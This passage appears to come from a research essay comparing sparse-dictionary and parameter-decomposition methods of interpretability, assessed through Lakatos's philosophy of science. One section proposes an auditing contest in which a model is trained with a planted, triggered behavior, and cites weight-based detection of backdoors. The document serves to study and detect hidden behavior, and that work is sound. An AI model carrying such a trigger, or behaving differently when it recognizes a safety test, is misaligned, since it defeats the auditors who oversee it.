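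### A cheaper method with different parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, reduce the cost much further. Like VPD, they write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W \approx \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$. But they limit the number of nonzero entries in all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ together, so each piece reads only some of the input's coordinates and writes to only some of the output's. Within that limit, they minimize the error in the matrix's output on sample activations:

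$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big\|Wx - \sum_i u_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\Big\|^2$$

This took a few thousand tokens for one matrix of GPT-2 small, compared with about a million for the methods that require training. A variant that fits the weights directly needs no data.

Sparse weight decomposition produces parts with the same rank-one form as VPD's, but it favors parts with few connections, whereas VPD looks for parts that the network seldom needs. It also doesn't use ablations to find them. Researchers decide afterward which parts matter for a particular task.

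A small number of connections is weak evidence that a mechanism is simple. The residual stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, so a piece that writes to 50 of them isn't obviously simpler than one that writes to all 768.

Yan and colleagues report that their circuits need fewer connections than those of transcoders or VPD for the same effect on a task. Part of this advantage follows from VPD's design, since each of its subcomponents of that GPT-2 matrix has up to 3,840 connections. The paper also reports that the circuits use fewer pieces, which is a fairer measure. The ordinary version of VPD reproduced the model's predictions too poorly to be included in the comparison, so Yan and colleagues replaced its main loss with one based on the matrix's own output. As in the tests by Cao and colleagues, researchers with a competing method ran VPD on one matrix at a time.

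The largest model they used was Qwen3.5-27B, but they replaced only one of its matrices. In GPT-2 small they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, which gave a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero entries further reduced the loss to 3.44. That training rewarded predicting the next token correctly, not matching the original model, so the improved version may no longer compute in the same way as the original.

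Yan and colleagues also edited GPT-2 using the direction that one piece reads. After "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, which increases the odds by about a quarter. For a similar gain, its side effects on seven unrelated prompts were smaller than a LoRA's. An edit based directly on the prompt's own activation did even better. They warn that their pieces aren't unique and don't guarantee that a model is safe.

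### Cost and size

VPD trained on 13.1 billion tokens to decompose its four-layer model, which had itself trained on 52 billion. Each transcoder in the comparison trained on 500 million. Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so VPD's importance network, with about 540 million weights, took an estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Training the original model took about 2 × 10¹⁹. Decomposing the model therefore took at least twice as much computation as training it. Even the CSS decomposition, which used 7% as much computation as VPD, took at least a seventh as much as training the model.

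If the importance network had to grow in proportion to the model, a model with 27 billion weights would need one with about 500 billion. It may not have to, since Vigouroux and Sharkey used a much simpler network, with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, for the two "import" prompts. But Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger importance networks, and deeper models may need longer searches for damaging masks. Three of VPD's settings also usually need extensive tuning for each new model, which takes a lot of compute when every attempt is a long training run.

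By contrast, OpenAI has trained dictionaries on GPT-4, and Anthropic has trained them on Claude models. These dictionaries are incomplete, but researchers can use them to study behavior that a model with 67 million weights doesn't have, such as recognizing a safety test. This makes dictionaries much more practical for auditing current models.

### A fair contest

Nanda argues that interpretability researchers need objective tasks because they can otherwise easily fool themselves. A task for comparing the two approaches should come from someone who favors neither, and how it is scored should not depend on either approach's parts.

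One suitable task is to find a planted behavior. The organizers would train a model to do something odd under certain conditions, such as recommending one brand whenever a text mentions a particular city. One team would use dictionaries and another parameter decomposition. Each would have to name the behavior and its trigger, then remove the behavior with as little damage to the model as possible. A third team would use only probes, steering vectors, LoRAs and prompting, since such tools have already beaten both approaches on some tasks.

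The way the organizers plant the behavior could favor one side. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that examines the weights of fine-tuned models, though it isn't a parameter decomposition. The method detected every use of the backdoors planted in its test models and 91% of queries about material the models had been trained to forget. Fine-tuning may therefore leave a trace that makes the task too easy for anyone studying weights. To avoid this, the organizers could mix examples of the behavior into the model's original training data.

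Before anyone makes an edit, the teams could also predict how much it would raise the loss on various kinds of text. Half the edits would change weights and half would change activations. In the German edit, for example, someone who trusted the subcomponent's label would have predicted no harm to French, Spanish or Italian, and would have been wrong about Italian. The organizers should compare every prediction with a simple one, such as the average damage from other edits of the same size.

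Each team's computing budget should cover finding its parts. In a small model, both teams could run a full decomposition within that budget. In a model with billions of weights, the parameter team would probably have to use targeted decomposition, and it wouldn't know which texts to target. A dictionary could help find suspicious texts, so the organizers should also accept an entry that uses a dictionary to locate the behavior and parameter decomposition to remove it.

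## Whether these are rival research programs in Lakatos's sense

A team can use both approaches, finding a behavior with a dictionary and removing it with parameter decomposition. But researchers have to choose between the two if the approaches rest on assumptions that can't both be true. The philosopher Imre Lakatos set out how to judge between such research programs in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", published in 1970 in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*.

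### Hard cores and protective belts

Lakatos began with the problem that an experiment can contradict a theory without showing that scientists should drop it. To predict where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, but also assumptions about the masses of other bodies and how the atmosphere bends light. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, any of these may be wrong. Scientists can therefore always save a theory by changing one of the other assumptions, and Lakatos wanted a rule for telling good changes from evasions.

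Lakatos applied his rule to a whole series of theories, which he called a research program. The theories in a program share a hard core of assumptions. In Newton's program, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The other assumptions form a protective belt around the core, and researchers adjust the belt when a prediction fails. He called this policy of sparing the core the program's negative heuristic.

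A program also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for developing the belt. Newton started with a single point-like planet and a fixed sun. He then let both move around their common center of gravity, added more planets, and gave them size. He made these changes because he knew his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them, not because observations had contradicted him.

A program is progressive if its changes lead it to predict new, unexpected facts and some of these predictions come true. One of Lakatos's examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, is Halley's comet. Edmond Halley observed part of its path, used Newton's mechanics to calculate the rest, and correctly predicted its return decades later. A program degenerates if its changes only account for known problems, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos asked that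 every change add to what the program predicts, but that experiments confirm these additions only now and then.

### The weight of chlorine

One of Lakatos's main cases began in 1815, when William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, because all atoms are built from hydrogen atoms. But chemists measured chlorine's atomic weight as about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and overturned several accepted purification techniques in trying to improve them, but they still didn't get a whole number for chlorine. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and called the idea "without foundations". Another chemist, Marignac, immediately replied that the methods might still be at fault.

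Both sides had assumed that chemistry can separate any two pure elements. In the early twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school dropped this assumption. Chlorine has two kinds of atom that behave alike in chemical reactions, about three-quarters of them with a weight near 35 and the rest near 37:

$$0.75 \times 35 + 0.25 \times 37 = 35.5$$

Lakatos concludes that there was never a good reason to abandon Prout's program, although it lived with this anomaly for about a century and the solution came from a different program. (He admits to tidying up the history. Prout himself thought that chlorine weighed exactly 36.)

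For this reason Lakatos rejects instant verdicts. Scientists recognize an experiment as crucial only in hindsight, when one program has explained the result and the other has repeatedly failed to. He also thinks scientists should shelter a young program from an established competitor for a while, provided the young program's changes would count as progress if the competitor didn't exist.

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos whose reply appeared in the same volume, objected that such standards have practical force only if they come with a time limit. Prout's program seemed hopeless to Stas in 1860 and brilliant to physicists sixty years later. If scientists may wait for a program to recover, they can always wait a little longer, so calling it "degenerating" doesn't rule out continuing it. Adding a time limit would lay Lakatos's rule open to much the same objection that he raised against hasty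 refutation.

Feyerabend is right that Lakatos's scheme gives no rule for when to abandon a research program. We can still use it to assess a program's record so far, by checking whether a change led to a new prediction and whether the prediction came true.

### What makes a fact new

How a research program scores depends on which facts count as new. If a fact is new only when nobody knew it beforehand, Einstein gets no credit for explaining an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. In 1973 Elie Zahar suggested instead that a fact is new for a hypothesis if it wasn't part of the problem that led to the hypothesis, a criterion Carrier discusses in *On Novel Facts*. Mercury's orbit then counts in Einstein's favor, because he didn't construct his theory to explain it. John Worrall summarized the principle as a ban on using a fact twice, first to build a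 theory and then to support it.

Worrall later applied this idea to adjustable numbers, which matter a great deal in machine learning. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* is an experiment in which light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits and forms bright bands on a screen. According to the wave theory, the distance between bands is

$$\Delta y = \frac{\lambda L}{d}$$

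where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $L$ is the distance to the screen and $d$ is the distance between the slits. The theory doesn't say what $\lambda$ is for sodium light. Suppose the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is 1 m away, and the bands are 1.18 mm apart. A physicist can then calculate a wavelength of about 590 nanometers. The theory now fits the measurement perfectly, but a different spacing would simply have given a different wavelength, so the fit does little to support the theory itself. Moving the slits to 1 mm apart provides a real test, because the spacing should fall to 0.59 mm.

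Using the same data to form a hypothesis and to support it isn't always a mistake. Deborah Mayo notes that if a teacher calculates a class's average exam score from the students' scores, those scores are excellent evidence for the average. She worries more about searching data for patterns. If psychologists compare dozens of childhood experiences with dozens of adult traits, some strong correlations will appear by chance, and a hypothesis formed afterward to fit one of them hasn't passed a serious test.

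Alan Musgrave noticed that Zahar's criterion has its own drawback. If two scientists arrived at the same theory from different problems, the same fact would support one scientist's theory but not the other's. Carrier adds that historians often can't establish what the original problem was. For example, they disagree about whether Lavoisier's theory of oxygen began with burning diamonds, acids, fizzing, or metals that gain weight when heated.

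Carrier's own criterion, which doesn't rely on biography, is that a hypothesis that explains a troublesome fact should also explain at least one independent fact that the competing theory gets wrong or doesn't cover.

### Two candidate hard cores

Neither dictionary researchers nor those who divide weights have published a list of assumptions they refuse to give up, so their hard cores have to be reconstructed from how they argue. A plausible reconstruction is:

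| | Sparse dictionaries | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the parts | Features are directions in activation space | Mechanisms are vectors in weight space that add up to the network's weights |
| Sparsity | Few features are present on any one input | The network needs few mechanisms on any one input |
| Basic unit | Features, which connect to form circuits | Mechanisms, with features defined as whatever activates them |

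The first two rows don't conflict. In the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, each column of the weight matrix is both the direction of a feature and a rank-one mechanism, so both descriptions are correct. Parameter decomposition also relies on directions, since every subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to another.

The third row does contain a disagreement. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) concludes that computations are more fundamental than representations. For example, if a layer rotates every activation in a plane, then on this account researchers should find a single component for the rotation rather than a long list of latents.

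But researchers have to protect a hard core, and it isn't clear that many protect this one. In an essay defending sparse autoencoders, agarriga suggests replacing the assumption that features are directions. Among those who divide weights, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that components add up to the original matrix, and Chrisman and colleagues had already omitted it in L3D. Sharkey conceded to Filan that mechanisms might also turn out to have a hidden geometry, which is one of his complaints about features.

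Researchers on both sides do protect the more general assumptions that a network consists of many simple parts, that it uses only a few of them on each input, and that a good division gives a short and accurate description. Sharkey contrasts his emphasis on description length with the emphasis on sparsity in work on dictionaries, but acknowledges that Ayonrinde and others have already used description length to choose between dictionaries.

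The two groups also share tools, including ablation, the intruder test and attribution graphs, and they have some members in common. Sharkey helped introduce sparse dictionaries to the field in 2022, and Bussmann designed the Matryoshka autoencoder before working on VPD.

### Parameter decomposition's record

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues predicted that their components would not split the way latents do, and Sharkey repeated the prediction in June. In May 2026, VPD used roughly the same number of subcomponents whether it had half or four times the usual number available, while transcoders used nearly all the latents they had.

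By Lakatos's original standard, this is a success, because the prediction came before the result and the theory behind dictionaries gave no reason to expect it. By Zahar's standard it counts for much less, since splitting was part of the problem from the start, and Sharkey says that parameter decomposition was "designed primarily to solve" the anomalies of dictionaries. His explanation was also incomplete. He credited the requirement that components add up to the original weights, but Bushnaq and colleagues' lookup table meets that requirement and still has a separate component for every input, so the masks are needed too.

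Sharkey also expected mechanisms to extend across attention heads, and VPD found a single pair of subcomponents that directs attention to the previous token in several heads. VPD could find such a pair because it treats each layer's query weights as one matrix, but it wasn't designed to find this one, and ablation confirmed the pair's role. This is a new fact by either standard, though a small one.

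Vigouroux and Sharkey had the clearest success, though an even smaller one, when they correctly predicted that exchanging the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents would swap a model's completions for "numpy" and "pandas".

Other changes were responses to problems. SPD replaced APD's gradients with ablations because APD had failed on networks with an extra matrix in the middle, and SPD succeeded there. Lakatos regards competition between successive versions of a program as routine, and in this case the later version was clearly better. SPD also removed the need to choose $k$. This was a real improvement, because the team had searched for values of $k$ that gave the answer they expected, so Mayo's warning about searches applies to APD's results.

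Bushnaq and colleagues added the search for worst-case masks after they discovered how much random masks had missed. It is still a better kind of repair than it may seem, because Braun and colleagues had required from the beginning that researchers be able to remove unneeded components in any combination. A harsher test was therefore the obvious next step, much as giving the planets size was for Newton.

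The frequency penalty, which Bushnaq and colleagues added when they saw subcomponents with two unrelated roles, is harder to judge. Zahar distinguished three ways a change can be ad hoc: it makes no new predictions, none of its new predictions have been confirmed, or it doesn't fit the program's heuristic. The penalty fits the heuristic because it has a rationale in description length, although its formula came largely from trial and error. It also implies that subcomponents with several roles should become rarer in other models without new tuning. Cao and colleagues obtained low intruder scores for VPD on larger models, which is not encouraging, but these scores don't isolate the penalty's effect.

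The cutoff of 0.1 in the intruder test, like the wavelength in Worrall's example, is not determined by theory. VPD's good score on the four-layer model therefore needs a further test with the cutoff already fixed. Cao and colleagues ran that test, using the same cutoff on three other models. The cutoff raised VPD's score substantially on GPT-2 small but hardly at all on the two larger models.

Dropping the requirement of complete robustness looks most like degeneration. Braun and colleagues required the output to survive the removal of any combination of unneeded components. Bushnaq and colleagues require it to survive only the ablations researchers are likely to perform, and their decomposition fails under longer searches for damaging ablations. The weaker requirement rules out less, and Lakatos counts a change that only reduces a theory's content as a step backward.

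Their reason for the change is that circuits interfere with one another in superposition. Lakatos would count this reason as scientific only if it also explained something new. It could, because it predicts that masks found on one batch of texts will do much less damage on another. If someone confirmed this prediction, the retreat would have led to a discovery about networks.

### The record of dictionaries

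Most changes to how researchers train dictionaries have also been repairs. TopK autoencoders avoid the penalty that shrank latent values. Matryoshka autoencoders greatly reduce absorption, and they also less often merge independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into one latent. Fixing two faults with one change makes the repair more credible by Carrier's criterion, but the second fix adds little by Zahar's if both faults were already part of the problem the method was designed to solve.

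Error terms are harder to defend as progress. They make an attribution graph agree exactly with the model on its prompt, however poor the dictionary is, so this agreement isn't evidence that the dictionary is good. The best defense is agarriga's point that a large error term at least warns researchers that the dictionary has missed something important.

Transcoders and attribution graphs are different. Researchers had planned to work out how features affect one another since before dictionaries, and it was the natural next step once they had a way to find features. The graphs led to perhaps the most surprising result in this literature, that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before it begins the line. Nobody had built the method to fit this result, and Lindsey and colleagues had expected the opposite.

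Still, it is hard to say which theory deserves credit for this finding. The assumption that features are directions doesn't imply that a language model plans its rhymes. The graph revealed the planning without anyone having to predict it, as a telescope can reveal a moon.

The disappointing comparisons with simple probes led some defenders to narrow their claims. Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts nobody has specified, but no longer for detecting known ones. Their new claim still makes predictions, although narrowing a claim after a failure is usually a bad sign. Anthropic's use of latents to investigate Claude Mythos Preview is the kind of case where the narrower claim should hold. The headline study is weaker support because Peng and colleagues based their claim partly on it.

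On this record, dictionaries have revealed more unexpected facts about what models do than parameter decomposition has. The successes of parameter decomposition concern the parts themselves, and they all come from small networks.

### Sharkey's waves

Sharkey describes the same history in the terms of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whom Lakatos was answering. Kuhn held that scientists normally solve puzzles within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. In his account, anomalies pile up until the field enters a crisis, and eventually a new paradigm replaces the old one.

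Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, a tradition of modeling the mind with neural networks. Neuroscientists already thought that networks represent things and that representations are spread over many neurons. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel worked out what neurons in the visual system do by finding the stimuli that excited them, much as interpretability researchers now look for the texts that activate a latent. Neuroscientists also cool or burn parts of the brain to see what changes, which is a form of ablation.

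Within this larger paradigm, Sharkey sees smaller ones, which he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, showing that a network had understandable structure was a contribution in itself. That wave ran into trouble over polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, followed by sparse dictionaries. By June 2025 Sharkey thought it had entered a crisis too. His list of anomalies includes the lack of a definition of a feature, features with several dimensions, feature splitting and absorption, and representations spread over layers. He thought the disappointing results from Smith and colleagues had finally brought on the crisis.

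In theory, parameter decomposition offers an answer to each of these conceptual problems, and Sharkey suggests that it might contribute to a third wave. But he writes that these early ideas "certainly do not yet constitute" one, and the methods available at the time were neither scalable nor robust enough to show that the anomalies disappear in practice. VPD has since made progress on scale, but its runs agree poorly with one another, which is an anomaly much like those on Sharkey's list.

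Adam Shai, commenting on the post, doubted that there was a new paradigm. He took Sharkey's description of parameter decomposition, replaced parameters with activations, and defined mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations. The new description made just as much sense, and it matched what the field was already doing. Shai suspected that researchers had used words such as "feature" loosely, and that most already cared only about representations that play a part in a mechanism.

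Sharkey replied that he hadn't called it a new paradigm or even a new wave. He agreed that it keeps most ideas of the second wave, but thought it would make researchers less confused about what features and circuits are.

Another reader questioned the claim that no mechanism can be missing if the components add up to the original weights. Researchers might explain many small components but be left with a large one they can't explain, which would play the same role as a dictionary's error term. The objection is more relevant now that targeted decomposition deliberately puts most of the network into a catch-all component.

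Kuhn and Lakatos would interpret the discontent that Sharkey describes differently. Lakatos thought a crisis in Kuhn's sense was a fact about scientists' psychology, and that competing programs usually exist side by side. The period since June 2025 fits Lakatos's view better. Anthropic used sparse dictionaries to audit new models while Goodfire developed and published VPD, and the field didn't settle on a successor.

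### Rivals, branches or instruments

The two approaches are arguably rivals. Lakatos observed that competing programs often begin with different parts of a subject and come into conflict as they grow. In optics, Newton's program first dealt with how light bends and Huygens's with how it interferes. Similarly, dictionaries were first used to study what activations contain, and parameter decomposition to study how toy networks compute. Now both are used to explain the same MLPs and to graph how a model reaches a prediction. If one method divides a layer into color and shape and the other into "blue square" and "red circle", at most one of them has found the variables the layer uses.

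Lakatos also described new programs that build on older ones they contradict. Bohr's model of the atom relied on classical electromagnetism, even though that theory implied such atoms would collapse. The two coexisted until the newer physics was strong enough to compete. Parameter decomposition could develop the same way, since it has borrowed many of its tools from research on sparse dictionaries.

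For now, parameter decomposition and sparse dictionaries are better described as branches of one program than as rivals. Their researchers protect the same core assumptions and disagree mainly about assumptions that both sides are willing to change. ASPD combines the two without contradiction, which would be impossible if their core assumptions conflicted.

Cao and colleagues go further and treat the transcoder as a kind of parameter decomposition, but this works only without the requirements that VPD's developers care about most. Even full equivalence wouldn't make either approach redundant. Lakatos recommended developing both programs when a version of one is mathematically equivalent to a version of the other, because they may still suggest different next steps. For example, dividing weights leads researchers to ask which parts can be removed together, while dividing activations leads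 them to ask what a set of texts has in common.

Parameter decomposition and sparse dictionaries may conflict more sharply with Cammarata's view that most neurons already have one main function than with each other. Both assume that a network's own neurons are the wrong units and that researchers need an optimization procedure to find better ones. If Cammarata is right, much of the work on both was unnecessary.

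It is also possible that Lakatos's scheme doesn't suit this subject. A training objective isn't a claim about the world, so it can't be refuted. It may be more like a microscope, which people judge by what it lets them see and by whether other instruments agree. This would explain why the rhyme result is valuable although no theory predicted it, and why laboratories use dictionaries, probes and steering vectors together without worrying whether their assumptions match.

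Lakatos called a field immature if it advances by trial and error, with no unifying idea to guide the next step, even when some of its predictions come true. The formula for the frequency penalty and the choice of cutoffs fit that description, but the moves from single latents to circuits and from random masks to worst-case ones don't.

The comparison with instruments is right about how auditors use these methods, but it leaves out claims that researchers make about the networks themselves. Superposition is a hypothesis about how networks store features, and parameter linearity is one about how their mechanisms combine. Either could be false whatever method researchers use. If mechanisms don't combine by addition, parameter decomposition will also be a poor instrument.

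### Pursuing a method without accepting it

None of this settles what researchers should work on. Larry Laudan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* groups with Kuhn and Lakatos, distinguished accepting a research tradition (treating it as the best available now) from pursuing it (spending time developing it). According to von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Laudan considers it rational to pursue a tradition if it has been making progress faster than its rivals.

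By this rule, parameter decomposition is worth pursuing. In sixteen months it went from dividing a toy model with five features to dividing 28 million weights in a language model. Dictionaries had already reached production models by 2024, and many of the improvements since then have been to their reliability. A researcher could therefore work on VPD while relying on dictionaries to audit a current model, without deciding which approach is correct. This also weakens Feyerabend's objection, because a researcher can decide to work on something without a final verdict or a time limit.

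However, the rule favors new methods too much, because a new method starts with the easiest problems and so tends to improve quickly at first. Going from five features to a small transformer may be weak evidence about the next step, especially when decomposing that transformer took at least twice as much computation as training it. Von Eckardt also criticizes the rule, focusing on whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

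### The charge against the whole field

If the two approaches are branches of one program, evidence against their shared assumptions counts against both. Some commenters on Sharkey's post thought those assumptions were at fault. Shai noted that for several years researchers have had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on, and took the modest results as weak evidence that the whole framework is wrong. Sharkey agreed that it might be, but thought the right framework was probably closer to current ideas than Shai did. TsviBT asked what to call a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the questions that matter most. Another commenter complained that mechanistic interpretability keeps repeating failures that researchers in explainable AI, an older and broader field, had already documented.

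The laboratories' decisions seem to support these critics. For Lakatos, rejecting a program meant in practice that one stopped working on it. By that definition, DeepMind's team partly rejected sparse autoencoders in 2025, and Anthropic's team has moved away from its goal of fully decomposing networks. But Lakatos also remarked that scientists often leave a struggling program because another one offers easier successes. Some chemists left Prout's program in the nineteenth century, though its central idea later turned out to be largely right.

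Lakatos usually required a better program before scientists eliminated an old one. A replacement for sparse dictionaries and parameter decomposition would have to explain why swapping a few latents turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", and why rescaling one subcomponent destroyed a model's German but not its French. Probes and steering vectors don't explain such results. A probe, for example, can detect a concept without explaining how the model computes it. Lakatos may not always have required a replacement, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he seemed willing to let people give up Marxism, his standard example of a degenerating program, whether or not they had a progressive alternative.

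The field doesn't meet Lakatos's definition of degeneration as long as it keeps producing facts like the early choice of a rhyme or the pair of subcomponents that works across attention heads. The critics have a stronger case when they judge it by its original ambition of explaining whole networks. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. With only the parts that VPD marks as needed, a very small model performs only about as well as it did after an eighth of its training.
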